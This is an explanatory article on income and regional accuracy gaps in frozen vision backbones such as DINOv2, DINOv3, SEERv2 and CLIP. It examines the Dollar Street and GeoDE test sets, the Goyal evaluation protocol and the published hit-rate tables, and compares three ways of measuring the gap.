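# Geographic and income disparities in frozen vision features, and how the choice of pretraining data changes them

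## What frozen image features are and how the gap was found

Computer-vision systems recognise household objects less reliably in photographs from poor homes than from rich ones, and less reliably in photographs from Africa than from Europe. Researchers at Facebook measured this gap in commercial image-recognition services in 2019. Later work found it in the general-purpose networks that developers increasingly use to build such services, and found that its size depends partly on the images used to train the networks.

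### Backbones and pretraining

A backbone is a neural network that turns an image into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the image's features. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) describes a backbone from Meta that outputs 1,536 numbers for each photograph. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a person could name, and the useful information is in the list as a whole. After successful training, two photographs of kettles get similar lists, and photographs of a kettle and a bicycle get dissimilar ones.

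Pretraining is the stage in which developers set the network's internal weights (1.1 billion of them in the DINOv2 case) on a large collection of images, before anyone has chosen a particular task. For CLIP, an image-and-text model from OpenAI, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that one of the larger versions took 18 days to train on 592 graphics processors. Organisations without such hardware download a finished backbone. They can fine-tune it, which means continuing to train all its weights on images from their own task, or they can leave the weights unchanged and use its output directly, which is called using frozen features.

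Frozen features are attractive because one pass through the backbone can serve many tasks. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) froze a backbone of 7 billion weights and trained an object detector of 100 million weights on top of it. The detector scored slightly higher on a standard benchmark than systems whose developers had retrained the whole network. They also used the same frozen backbone for image classification, segmentation and tracking objects in video.

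### Three kinds of supervision

Pretraining needs a signal that tells the network when its output is wrong, and developers have three common sources for it.

With class labels, people assign each image a category from a fixed list, and training adjusts the network's weights until it predicts that category. Developers then discard the final prediction layer and use the output of the layer before it as the features. The standard dataset is ImageNet, which has 1.28 million labelled images in 1,000 categories. Labelling billions of images by hand is impractical.

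Text supervision, or weak supervision, replaces hand-made labels with words that already accompany images online. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022) examines a backbone trained on 3.6 billion public Instagram images and 27,000 hashtags. Its developers kept only hashtags that matched entries in WordNet, a dictionary of English, so a photograph with tags only in another language would often have been left out. CLIP uses whole captions. It trains an image network and a text network together on 32,768 image–caption pairs at a time, adjusting both so that each image's features lie close to those of its own caption and far from those of the others.

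Self-supervision uses images alone. In the method behind DINOv2, two copies of the network, a "student" and a "teacher", process different crops of the same photograph. Each copy converts its features into a probability distribution over a set of learned patterns, and training minimises

−Σ p_t log p_s

where p_t is the teacher's distribution and p_s the student's. The sum is small when the student's output on one crop matches the teacher's output on another. A second term hides parts of the image from the student and trains it to match the teacher's output for the hidden parts. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Since no words enter the process, everything the backbone picks up about household objects comes from the image collection, and it makes a large difference who assembled that collection and how. SEER, another Meta model, went to one extreme: its developers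 trained it on a random set of 1 billion Instagram images with no filtering at all.

Self-supervision was the weaker option for years. Siméoni and colleagues report that the best self-supervised result on ImageNet rose from 38.2% in 2018 to 88.4% in 2025, when the best text-supervised model reached 89.3%. A developer choosing a backbone today can therefore find strong models of either type.

### From features to a label

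To get an answer from frozen features, a developer adds a probe, a simple classifier trained on those features for one task. A linear probe has one weight per feature for each class. It computes a total for each class by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the products. It then picks the class with the highest total. A probe with 1,000 classes on the DINOv2 backbone has about 1.5 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in the backbone.

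Suppose, for illustration, that a backbone outputs only three numbers and a developer wants to tell soap from bread. She runs labelled photographs of both through the backbone and fits a probe, which ends up with weights (−1, 2, 1) for soap and (2, −1, 0) for bread. Then two new photographs of soap arrive:

| Photograph | Features | Soap score | Bread score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump bottle beside a sink | (0.2, 0.9, 0.6) | 2.2 | −0.5 | soap |
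| Handmade bar on a plate | (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) | −0.4 | 1.6 | bread |

The scores convert to a 94% probability of soap for the pump bottle and an 88% probability of bread for the bar. The developer can try to fix the mistake by adding photographs of handmade bars to her training set, which works if the backbone gives bars and loaves different features. If it gives both of them (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), no probe can separate them, because identical inputs produce identical outputs. In practice the features are more likely to be similar than identical, and the fix may then take more labelled examples than a small project has.

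Zero-shot classification needs no labelled examples, but it requires a backbone trained together with a text network, as CLIP was. The developer writes each class name into a phrase such as "A photo of a soap", and the text network converts the phrases into features. The predicted class is the one whose phrase has features closest in direction to those of the image. This is also a linear classifier, with the text network supplying the weights. On most of the datasets in the CLIP experiments, its accuracy was 10 to 25 percentage points below that of a fully trained probe, and the two accuracies had a correlation of 0.82 across datasets. A zero-shot classifier thus depends on the quality of the image features, much as a probe does, and also on how well an English class name fits the object in the picture.

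### How one backbone's weakness spreads

If other developers build a shopping app or an aid for blind users on the backbone that confuses soap and bread, they start from the same features and run into the same confusion. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues warned more generally in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) that all adapted models inherit the defects of the model beneath them, a passage quoted in *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025). The 2021 report left open how far shared training would lead to uniform failures and called for research on it.

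Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, planted a defect in a network by pretraining it on a version of ImageNet with a small yellow square added to some of the dog photographs. They then froze the network and retrained only its last layer on new tasks whose training images contained no such square. Adding the square to test images caused errors across the whole range of new tasks. They next scattered squares at random through the new training images, so that the square no longer predicted anything. Part of the defect still remained with frozen features, but it disappeared with full fine-tuning. The experiment is only an analogy for the income gap, because the planted square is a false cue, whereas the soap example involves a distinction the backbone never learned to make. It does show that careful task data may fail to correct a frozen backbone.

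The evidence is more mixed on whether systems with a common backbone fail the same people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, trained pairs of classifiers on photographs of celebrities, one to detect earrings and one to detect necklaces. They compared how often both failed on the same person with how often that would happen by chance. Probes on frozen CLIP features produced more shared failures than fine-tuned versions of CLIP, but networks trained from scratch on the celebrity photographs, with no pretrained backbone in common, produced the most. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the narrow training data was responsible.

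A linear probe has little room to compensate for what pretraining failed to teach, which makes frozen features hard to repair but also useful for measuring what the backbone learned. The CLIP researchers chose to evaluate with linear classifiers because fine-tuning can compensate for pretraining's failures and so hide them. When a probe does badly on photographs from poor homes, the backbone is a likely cause, although the probe's own training images can also be at fault.

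### The 2019 study

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic measurement of the income gap. It tested five commercial cloud services, from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, in the versions available in February 2019, and a sixth system, a network trained only on public data. The test images came from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries that records each home's country and monthly income. Dropping abstract categories such as "most loved item" left 117 classes.

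Commercial services return labels from their own vocabularies, so automatically comparing them with the Dollar Street labels would have marked many reasonable answers wrong. Human annotators instead judged whether any of a system's top five labels matched the true one. All the annotators lived in the United States. DeVries and colleagues acknowledged that this could bias the judgements, but thought from their own inspection that the effect was very small.

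All six systems were more accurate on photographs from richer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with less than $50 a month than for homes with more than $3,500. The paper does not make clear whether this means percentage points or a proportion, and its introduction mistakenly applies the figure to the error rate. Accuracy was also higher on photographs from the United States than on those from Somalia or Burkina Faso, by 15 to 20 percentage points according to the introduction and about 15 according to the results section.

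The gaps for some objects are much larger than these averages. In the twenty classes where DeVries and colleagues found the widest gaps between the richest and poorest homes, including beds, kitchens, stoves and toilets, the differences ran from roughly 22 to 38 points. Microsoft's service labeled a photograph of soap from a Nepali household living on $288 a month as food, cheese, bread, cake and sandwich, and the other five systems also labeled it as food. For soap in a British household living on $1,890 a month, the labels included sinks, toiletries and soap dispensers.

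DeVries and colleagues proposed two main causes, geography and language. They used location data from the photo-sharing site Flickr to map the origins of images in ImageNet and two other popular collections, COCO and OpenImages. Africa, India, China and South-East Asia supplied far fewer images than their populations would suggest. Researchers had also typically built such collections by searching the web for English nouns, which misses images tagged in other languages and objects with no English name. Even an exact translation can bring back different pictures. For example, a Flickr search for "wedding" in Hindi returned visibly different scenes from the same search in English.

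Accuracy rose with household income even among 2,221 photographs from India alone, which suggested that location did not explain the whole gap. Some of the measured gap may also come from the test labels. Dollar Street sometimes labels an object by its use, so pots and pans used to keep things cool in poor homes can be labeled "refrigerators", and a system that answers "pot" is arguably right.

The proposed causes were plausible, but the study did not test them. DeVries and colleagues mapped public image collections, which may differ from the five companies' training data, and did not retrain any system on a different mix of images. They suggested resampling by geography and training in several languages, but warned that both might not be enough. A commercial service also combines a backbone, a classifier and a label vocabulary, so an outside tester cannot tell which of them failed. In 2022,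 Goyal and colleagues ran Dollar Street tests on backbones whose training data they could describe and compare.

The gap persists in 2025 backbones. Siméoni and colleagues report that DINOv3's top five predictions include the right label for 69.6% of images from low-income homes and 90.9% from high-income homes. *STAMP* (2026), which presents a method for predicting how well models cope with unfamiliar images, finds that stronger models are more accurate for every income group but improve by more points on richer homes. That test used 1,600 photographs and included no home with an income below $210 a month, so it left out the poorest households.

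Anyone who trains, chooses or evaluates a backbone needs to know how large the gap is, what causes it, and which choices of pretraining data change it.

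## Choosing test images with known country and income

Measuring these disparities requires photographs labeled with the object, country and household income. Web images rarely include income, so researchers depend on a few small collections. Most published measurements use Dollar Street, which records income but covers few homes. GeoDE, the usual alternative, has about four times as many photographs per object but does not record income.

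### How Gapminder made Dollar Street

Dollar Street began as a public website for comparing everyday life at different incomes. Gapminder, a Swedish foundation, started collecting the photographs in 2014, according to the supplementary materials to *The Dollar Street Dataset* (Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes the fieldwork. Gapminder used demographic and health surveys to decide what kinds of families to seek. Professional and volunteer photographers then approached families, often with the help of a local "fixer". A photographer spent up to a day in each home, working through a list of up to 289 topics such as stoves, toothbrushes and favourite shoes. Families signed a consent form and received no money, though a photographer could give them a family portrait or a toy for the children.

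The monthly income attached to each home is an estimate of consumption, which includes the value of food the family grows for itself, according to Gapminder's *Dollar Street* page. Gapminder divides this total by the number of "adult equivalents" in the home and converts the result to US dollars, adjusted for local prices. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) gives the weighting as the OECD's modified scale, which counts the first adult as 1, each further adult as 0.5 and each child as 0.3. A couple with two children and total consumption of $420 a month would therefore be listed at $200.

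The families reported their own incomes. In *How the Household's Incomes on Dollar Street are calculated*, Gapminder acknowledges that detailed questions about consumption would be the proper method. Its staff sometimes correct a figure that looks wrong by checking it against possessions in the photographs, so no family with a car appears below $240 a month. The incomes of the corrected homes therefore depend partly on the photographs. The price adjustments date from 2011. These incomes are good enough to sort homes into broad groups, but a difference between $180 and $220 means little.

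### Why papers report different sizes

The 2019 study used 264 homes. Goyal and colleagues used 16,073 photographs from 289 homes and matched the photographs' 108 concepts by hand to 94 ImageNet classes. The release that Gaviria Rojas and colleagues describe has 38,479 photographs from 404 homes in 63 countries, covering 289 topics.

The image counts differ partly because the website keeps growing and partly because it offered no bulk download for years, so each team collected its own copy. *Classification for everyone* (2023) describes scraping about 30,000 photographs from the site page by page, while the version in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) has 23,724. MLCommons, a non-profit that maintains machine-learning datasets, left out of its 2022 release any photographs with outdated consent or non-commercial licences.

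Researchers then use only the part of the collection that suits their test. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues kept only topics with an ImageNet counterpart and at least 50 photographs, which left 21,536 images. *Digital Divides in Scene Recognition* (2024) used 1,193 photographs of kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms.

As a result, hit rates from two papers are comparable only if both used the same photographs and class list. Some published figures also contain errors. Goyal and colleagues give the lowest income as $27 in one place and $67 in another. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues report 17,080 photographs from the Americas and 7,702 from Asia, but their country counts add up the other way round.

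### Region and income overlap

Goyal and colleagues sorted their 289 homes into three income buckets, with boundaries near $90 and $1,800 a month. Their household counts are the most important numbers for anyone who audits a backbone on Dollar Street:

| Income bucket | Africa | Asia | Europe | Americas | All regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 37 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 62 |
| Medium | 23 | 111 | 17 | 26 | 177 |
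| High | 3 | 17 | 17 | 13 | 50 |
| All incomes | 63 | 148 | 34 | 44 | 289 |

The low-income bucket contains no European homes, and the high-income bucket contains three African homes. Every hit rate for low-income homes is computed from 62 families, 37 of them in Africa.

Suppose a backbone's hit rate depended only on income, at 50% for low-income homes, 70% for medium and 80% for high. Averaged over the homes in the table, it would score 59% in Africa and 75% in Europe. An auditor comparing these averages would report a 16-point regional gap, even though the gap came entirely from the different mix of incomes in the two regions.

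Regional differences can also show up as income differences. A backbone whose hit rate depended only on region, at 55% in Africa, 65% in Asia, 70% in the Americas and 80% in Europe, would score 59% on low-income homes and 71% on high-income ones.

Some narrower comparisons are safer. Asia has homes in all three buckets, so an auditor can compare incomes there while holding the continent fixed. DeVries and colleagues did the same for a single country with their Indian photographs. The medium bucket has homes in all four regions, so an auditor can also compare regions within it, but it runs from $93 to about $1,700 a month, and its African homes may well be poorer on average than its European ones. No analysis of this version of the data can show how a backbone would do on poor European homes.

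Counting photographs instead of homes can make a small sample look adequate. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) gives counts by image, with 280 photographs from high-income African homes. If these come from about three homes, they show the same few kitchens and bathrooms repeatedly, which is why Goyal and colleagues average within each home before averaging across homes. Figures for single countries are even less reliable. Somalia, one of the countries that DeVries and colleagues compare with the United States, has 52 photographs in the 2022 release. That release has 115 more homes than the version in the table, so anyone using it should redo the household count first.

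### Labels that record use

Labelling objects by use, which put cooling pots under "refrigerators", suits the website because visitors learn a lot from seeing different objects with the same use side by side. Time's *This Designer Wants to Prove the World Isn't as Divided* describes how the poorest people clean their teeth with a twig or a finger, while a slightly richer family shares one plastic toothbrush. In a recognition test, though, a "toothbrush" photograph from a poor home may show a chewing stick or a hand.

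Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea ranked all photographs by how closely their CLIP features matched the topic name "toilet paper", and took as many from the top of the list as there were photographs with that label. This retrieved 86.5% of the toilet-paper photographs from the richest quarter of the data and 7.3% of those from the poorest. The label also covers photographs of grass, leaves and newspaper, so some of that difference probably reflects the labels rather than the backbone.

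A single photograph can also have several labels. Goyal and colleagues found the same image listed more than once within a home. They merged the copies, counted a photograph as correct if any of its labels was among the top five predictions, and ended up with 15,222 images. *DIG In* (Hall, Ross and colleagues, 2023), a study of image generators that uses Dollar Street for reference, dropped photographs with more than one object label. Merging gives these photographs extra chances to count as correct, so if objects with several uses are more common in poor homes, as seems likely, the two rules will produce different income gaps from the same features.

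Matching objects to ImageNet classes adds another bias, because it excludes objects that have no ImageNet class. Many of these are probably the objects that a backbone trained on Western photographs represents least well.

### A set organised by function

In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2026) addressed the label problem by relabelling the 2022 release of Dollar Street so that each photograph has both a function, such as "cleaning teeth", and an object name, such as "chewing stick". Under "sleeping", the Atlas has a French bed, a Nepali charpai (a woven cot) and a Malawian straw mat. It covers 46 functions and 288 objects, and each of its 367 function-object pairs has at least one published source, usually an ethnography.

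Much of the labelling was automatic. GPT-4o wrote a short description of each topic's function. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, captioned each photograph, and GPT-4 identified which object in the caption served the function. The researchers corrected 1,458 object names by hand. Twenty-one people from seven countries checked a sample of the function descriptions against photographs from their own country and accepted 90% of them. They did not check the object names, and the captioning model may be weaker on photographs from poor homes.

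GPT-4o also judged that, on average, 38% of the photographs in a topic showed an object that did not match the topic's name. Some of these mismatches may only be differences in wording, but the figure is high enough to cast doubt on any gap measured with the original labels alone.

Nwatu, Bai and colleagues then tested CLIP with functions in place of topic names, for example "an object that provides heat for cooking food" instead of "stove". The difference in retrieval between the richer and poorer halves of the data shrank by a median of 6 points per topic. The image features were identical in both runs, so at least part of the original gap came from the wording of the prompts. But overall retrieval got worse, so results on the richer homes must have fallen. Prompts that combined the topic name with the function did better on poor homes and slightly worse on rich ones.

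The Atlas contains no new photographs, so it has the same homes as the 2022 release and the same overlap between region and income. Nwatu, Bai and colleagues searched the class lists of seven widely used image collections for the Atlas's 100 rarest objects, which include the calabash and the earthen pot. Thirty-four of the objects were in none of the lists, and GeoDE had none of the 100.

### Small objects and GeoDE

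Many Dollar Street topics are rooms or activities, and a photograph may be filed under both "spices" and "adding spices to food while cooking", with the spices a minor detail of the scene. Object size matters because a backbone receives a shrunken copy of the photograph. At a common setting, DINOv2 takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into 256 squares. An object that fills a quarter of the frame covers about 64 squares, and one that fills 2% covers about five. A miss on the smaller object may reflect its size more than how well the backbone recognizes spices from Myanmar. *Pinpointing* labels Dollar Street photographs with factors that describe how each differs from a typical example of its class, which helps identify such cases.

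*GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) avoids most of these difficulties by controlling how people take the pictures. Its 61,940 photographs come from more than 4,500 people recruited through Appen, a company that finds paid workers online. Each person had to take new photographs with Appen's mobile app, showing a single object that was well lit, unobstructed and filled at least a quarter of the frame. Appen staff checked every submission by hand. Each image cost $1.08.

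GeoDE has 40 classes, half of them indoor objects such as stoves, hand soap and spices, and half outdoor ones such as houses, buses and religious buildings. Ramaswamy and colleagues chose classes that were likely to look different across the world. Among other methods, they looked for image tags that a classifier recognized much less well in one region when it was trained without images from there. Because the classes were chosen for their variety, a random selection of household goods might show a smaller regional gap than GeoDE does.

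GeoDE's photographs are divided about equally among Africa, the Americas (Central and South America only), East Asia, Europe, Southeast Asia and West Asia. South Asia is missing. Within each region, most photographs come from three or four countries; the African ones are mainly from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. To balance the dataset exactly, Hall and colleagues reduced it to 27 objects, with 180 photographs of each object from each region.

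GeoDE has no income data, and its contributors needed a phone and an internet connection, so very poor homes are probably underrepresented. Early contributors sent in too few photos of stoves, so the organisers clarified that a stove meant any electric, gas or induction cooking surface. That definition leaves out wood and charcoal, which many poor households cook with.

Ramaswamy and colleagues measured CLIP's accuracy at 85.8% on GeoDE's European photographs and 78.7% on its African ones. *DataComp* (2023), which compares ways of filtering web image–text pairs for training, found smaller gaps on GeoDE than on Dollar Street, both for its own models and for models trained on ImageNet. A plausible explanation is that GeoDE's photographs are clear close-ups taken by people with smartphones, though nobody has isolated this effect. A small gap on GeoDE is therefore weak evidence that a backbone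 works well on photographs from poor homes.

The two collections also differ enough that one cannot replace the other. On 13 shared classes, Ramaswamy and colleagues needed 3,000 GeoDE photographs to train a probe that did as well on Dollar Street as one trained on 250 Dollar Street photographs. Training on GeoDE still helps, since replacing most of a probe's ImageNet training images with GeoDE ones raised average accuracy on those classes in Dollar Street from 60% to 69%.

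Some newer "geographically diverse" collections consist of synthetic images. *GeoDiv* (2026), for example, has 160,000 images of ten kinds of object in 16 countries, all made with image generators to study the generators themselves. Each image's country label comes from its prompt, so these images cannot be used to measure how well a backbone recognises real homes in that country.

### Test photographs in the pretraining data

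Dollar Street photographs have been on Gapminder's public website for years, and MLCommons' *Dollar Street* page offers them under licences that permit commercial use. Copies circulate elsewhere, including a test split on Hugging Face. A web crawler gathering billions of images may well have collected some of them. Goyal and colleagues insist that models trained or pretrained on Dollar Street should not be tested on it, but a developer who downloads a pretrained backbone usually cannot check whether its training data included these photographs.

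An experiment by Gaviria Rojas and colleagues suggests how exposure to Dollar Street images could affect accuracy. Standard pretrained networks averaged 18.0% top-five accuracy on the poorest quarter of the data and 57.4% on the richest. After one network was fine-tuned on 60% of the data, its accuracy was about 75% at every income level on homes it had not trained on. Stray photographs among billions would have a much weaker effect than deliberate fine-tuning, but the risk remains that leaked images could narrow the gap on Dollar Street without improving accuracy on homes that look different from those in the collection.

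A developer who has the pretraining images can search them for near-copies of the test photographs and delete any matches. For other backbones, dates can help rule out overlap. GeoDE's contributors took their pictures for the dataset, so a backbone trained on images gathered before its 2023 release cannot have been trained on them. Dollar Street may also supply new test images, because its website has grown. Civic Tech Field Guide, a project directory, lists 469 families in 67 countries, compared with 404 homes in the 2022 release. Some of the extra families may be older ones that MLCommons excluded over consent, so the upload date of each home needs checking.

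### Which set to use

| Question | Best available photographs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the hit rate fall with income? | Dollar Street homes in Asia, or in one country | 20 low-income and 17 high-income Asian homes in the version of Goyal and colleagues |
| Does it differ by region at a similar income? | Dollar Street homes in the medium bucket | Incomes within the bucket vary almost twentyfold |
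| Does it differ by region for clear photographs of single objects? | GeoDE, with equal numbers per object and region | No incomes, no South Asia, probably few very poor homes |
| Does the gap come from the names of objects? | Dollar Street with the Atlas labels | Models produced many of the labels |
| Could the backbone have seen the test images? | GeoDE for backbones with pre-2023 data, or homes newly added to Dollar Street | New homes are few and need labels matched to the test |

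## Measuring the gap and reading the numbers

The published Dollar Street hit rates for SEERv2, DINOv2 and DINOv3 all come from a procedure that Goyal and colleagues set out in 2022, but comparing them still requires care. The income gap narrows or widens from SEERv2 to DINOv2 depending on the formula used to measure it, and two percentages quoted in the DINOv2 paper do not match its own table.

### The Goyal protocol

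A pretrained backbone outputs features, not labels, so it needs a classifier before it can be tested. Goyal and colleagues trained each network on ImageNet photographs to recognise the 94 ImageNet classes that match Dollar Street's concepts. They used no Dollar Street photographs in training, so the test measures how well a classifier trained on ImageNet stoves, for example, recognises the stoves in Dollar Street's photographs of 289 homes. A network that can already predict the right classes does not need this training.

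The classifier then lists its five most likely labels for each photograph, and the photograph counts as a hit if its true label is among them. With about a hundred classes, five random guesses would include the true label about 5% of the time. This scoring is lenient, so an app that shows its user only one label will have a lower hit rate than those published.

When a home has the same image under several labels, the protocol merges the copies, because ImageNet classifiers usually learn to give one label per image. That leaves 15,222 photographs, about 53 per home.

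The last step is averaging. The protocol computes a hit rate for each home and then takes the plain average across the homes in a group:

group hit rate = (1/H) Σ (hits in home h / photographs in home h)

where H is the number of homes in the group and the sum runs over those homes. Suppose a group has two homes, one with 120 photographs and a hit rate of 90%, the other with 20 photographs and a hit rate of 40%. Pooling all the photographs gives 83%, and averaging the homes gives 65%. DeVries and colleagues pooled photographs by country in 2019, so a family with many photographs counted for more.

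### Where the income buckets begin and end

The protocol assigns each home to a bucket with the formula

bucket = round(log(income) / 3)

where income is the monthly figure in dollars. Goyal and colleagues do not give the base of the logarithm, but it must be the natural one, because base 10 would put nearly every home in the same bucket. The rounded value changes from 1 to 2 when log(income) passes 4.5, which is an income of $90, and from 2 to 3 when it passes 7.5, which is $1,808. Dollar Street incomes run from about $27 to $10,000, so only the values 1, 2 and 3 occur, and these are the low, medium and high buckets.

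In their published household counts, Goyal and colleagues start the high bucket at $1,700, an income the formula would class as medium. This may be loose rounding. Anyone who rebuilds the buckets should check that they contain 62, 177 and 50 homes before comparing results.

A logarithmic scale suits income because an extra $50 a month matters far more to a household living on $60 than to one living on $6,000. The medium bucket is still very wide, with an upper limit about 20 times its lower limit. It includes families living on $95 and $1,700 a month but excludes a family living on $88.

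Other researchers divide the homes differently. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues compared the richest and poorest quarters of their photographs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEOBS*, a framework for measuring geographic bias, warn that conclusions from spatial data depend on how the analyst divides the map. The same is true of income, so two papers could report different gaps for the same backbone if one compared the richest and poorest buckets and the other the richest and poorest quarters.

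### Fine-tuned or frozen?

Goyal and colleagues did not design the protocol for frozen features. They describe building its classifiers by fine-tuning, and they suggest doing the same with self-supervised networks because those cannot otherwise predict labels. The resulting hit rate describes the backbone after extra training on ImageNet.

The SEERv2 results come from fine-tuned models. In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) used the same 127,000 images from ImageNet-22K, the larger version of ImageNet, to fine-tune every model they compared. The later DINOv2 and DINOv3 papers repeat the SEERv2 numbers unchanged, so they are fine-tuned results there too.

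It is unclear whether the DINOv2 results on Dollar Street come from frozen features. Oquab and colleagues write that they followed the Goyal protocol, but they do not mention freezing the backbone. In a related test, which checks for harmful labels on photographs of people, they froze the backbone, trained only a linear classifier and described this as a change to the protocol. They describe no such change for Dollar Street, which suggests that they fine-tuned the model. But they designed DINOv2 to work without fine-tuning, and almost all their other tests use frozen features. Siméoni and colleagues do not say whether they froze the backbone for DINOv3 on Dollar Street, although they did in their main tests.

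If the DINO teams froze their backbones, the published table compares one fine-tuned network with two frozen ones. Fine-tuning raised DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy from 86.5% to 88.5%, so freezing would probably have lowered the DINO models' scores a little, and the table would, if anything, understate their lead over SEERv2. The effect on the income gap is harder to predict, but fine-tuning on ImageNet might help most with objects that look like those in ImageNet, which are more common in rich homes.

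A developer who plans to use frozen features should also keep them frozen when rerunning the test, and train one linear classifier per backbone on the same ImageNet images. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that training on ImageNet can introduce its own bias, but argue that comparisons still work if every system is trained the same way. The standard linear probe of Oquab and colleagues tries 52 combinations of learning rate and input features and keeps the most accurate. Choosing the combination on Dollar Street photographs would tune the classifier to the test data, so the developer should choose it on ImageNet photographs held back from training.

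### The published hit rates

The table below gives hit rates in per cent. The supervised baseline, taken from the SEERv2 paper, has 700 million weights, was trained on ImageNet's labels and went through the same fine-tuning as SEERv2.

| Backbone | Low income | Medium income | High income | Europe | Americas | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised on ImageNet | 48.3 | 67.2 | 77.9 | 76.2 | 70.7 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
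| SEERv2 | 59.7 | 78.5 | 86.6 | 85.6 | 81.1 | 76.3 | 65.9 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4 | 83.3 | 90.5 | 89.7 | 86.2 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6 | 85.7 | 90.9 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 76.7 |

SEERv2 was trained on random Instagram images, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on automatically selected image collections. The models also differ in training method and in size, from 700 million to 10 billion weights, so the table can't show how much of any improvement came from the training images.

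Every row improves on the one above it in every column. The groups keep the same order in every row. Hit rates rise with income, and they are lowest for Africa and highest for Europe.

Such a table can be checked by comparing its income columns with its regional columns. Every home belongs to one income bucket and one region, so both sets of columns should give the same average over all 289 homes. Weighting each column by its number of homes gives 75.9% both ways for SEERv2 and 65.0% both ways for the supervised network. For DINOv2, the income columns give 81.1% and the regional columns 81.6%. Rounding can produce a difference of at most 0.1 percentage points, so the DINOv2 team probably averaged in a slightly different way or used a slightly different set of homes, unless one of the figures is a misprint. The DINOv3 averages, 83.1% and 83.3%, also differ by slightly more than rounding can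 produce.

Half a point is unimportant beside the 7.7 points that separate SEERv2 and DINOv2 on low-income homes, but it is a reason for caution about small differences, such as the 0.4 points between DINOv2 and DINOv3 on high-income homes.

### Three measures of one gap

DINOv2's hit rate is 67.4% for low-income homes and 90.5% for high-income homes. There are three common ways to turn such a pair into a single number.

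- The gap in points is the difference, 90.5 − 67.4 = 23.1. Out of every hundred photographs, the classifier recognises about 23 fewer in low-income homes.
- The relative drop divides that difference by the better hit rate, 23.1 / 90.5 = 25.5%. Low-income homes lose about a quarter of the correct answers that high-income homes get.
- The error ratio compares the misses, which are 32.6% and 9.5%. Dividing one by the other gives 3.4, so a photograph from a low-income home is 3.4 times as likely to go unrecognised.

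The same calculations for all four networks give the following results. The regional figures compare Africa with Europe.

| Backbone | Income gap in points | Income relative drop | Income error ratio | Regional gap in points | Regional relative drop | Regional error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised on ImageNet | 29.6 | 38.0% | 2.3 | 22.0 | 28.9% | 1.9 |
| SEERv2 | 26.9 | 31.1% | 3.0 | 19.7 | 23.0% | 2.4 |
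| DINOv2 | 23.1 | 25.5% | 3.4 | 15.7 | 17.5% | 2.5 |
| DINOv3 | 21.3 | 23.4% | 3.3 | 14.0 | 15.4% | 2.5 |

From SEERv2 to DINOv2, the income gap in hit rate shrank from 26.9 to 23.1 points, but the ratio of low-income to high-income miss rates rose from 3.0 to 3.4. The gap shrank because the hit rate rose by 7.7 points for low-income homes and 3.9 points for high-income homes. The ratio rose because the miss rate fell by 19% for low-income homes (from 40.3% to 32.6%) and by 29% for high-income homes (from 13.4% to 9.5%). If the miss rate had fallen by 29% for both groups, DINOv2's low-income hit rate would be 71.4% instead of 67.4%.

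Oquab and colleagues call DINOv2 slightly fairer than SEERv2 across regions and incomes. This is true when fairness is measured by the gap in points or the relative drop, but not by the error ratio.

The gap in percentage points tends to shrink as models improve, because no hit rate can exceed 100%. If a new backbone halved every group's miss rate, the gap in points would also halve, but the ratio of the miss rate for poor homes to the miss rate for rich homes would stay the same. The gap in points can therefore overstate progress among strong models.

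The error ratio misleads in the other direction. The supervised network has the best ratio of the four networks, 2.3, but it misses more than half of the photographs from low-income homes. DINOv3 misses 30% of them, so it serves those homes better despite its worse ratio. Anyone reporting a gap should therefore also report the hit rate of the worse-served group.

Both Goyal papers use a fourth calculation, the relative improvement in a group's hit rate. In the SEERv2 paper, Goyal and colleagues report that SEERv2 improved on the supervised network by 24% for low-income homes and 11% for high-income homes, and they stress that the groups with the worst results gained most. But the same gain in points is always a larger relative improvement for a group that starts lower. A gain of 10 points is a 20% improvement from a hit rate of 50% and a 12.5% improvement from 80%. Low-income homes did gain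 more points (11.4 against 8.7), but their misses fell by 22%, compared with 39% for high-income homes.

Which measure to use depends on the decision. The gap in percentage points suits a developer who wants to know how many more photographs a product will recognise in one home than in another. The error ratio is better when each mistake has consequences for the user, as in an aid for blind people, because it measures how much more often the product fails some users than others.

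The error ratio is also the most sensitive to bad test labels. Goyal and colleagues warn that error rates are unreliable when the data do not list every label that could be correct for an image. Suppose that 4% of photographs in both groups have labels that no reasonable classifier would predict. Excluding those misses would raise DINOv3's error ratio from 3.3 to 5.2 but leave the gap at 21.3 points. Small flaws in the labels affect the ratio more as hit rates for rich homes approach 100%. If the problem affected 12% of low-income photographs and 4% of high-income ones, which is conceivable because Dollar Street labels objects by use, the corrected gap would shrink to 13.3 points.

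### Percentages that do not match the tables

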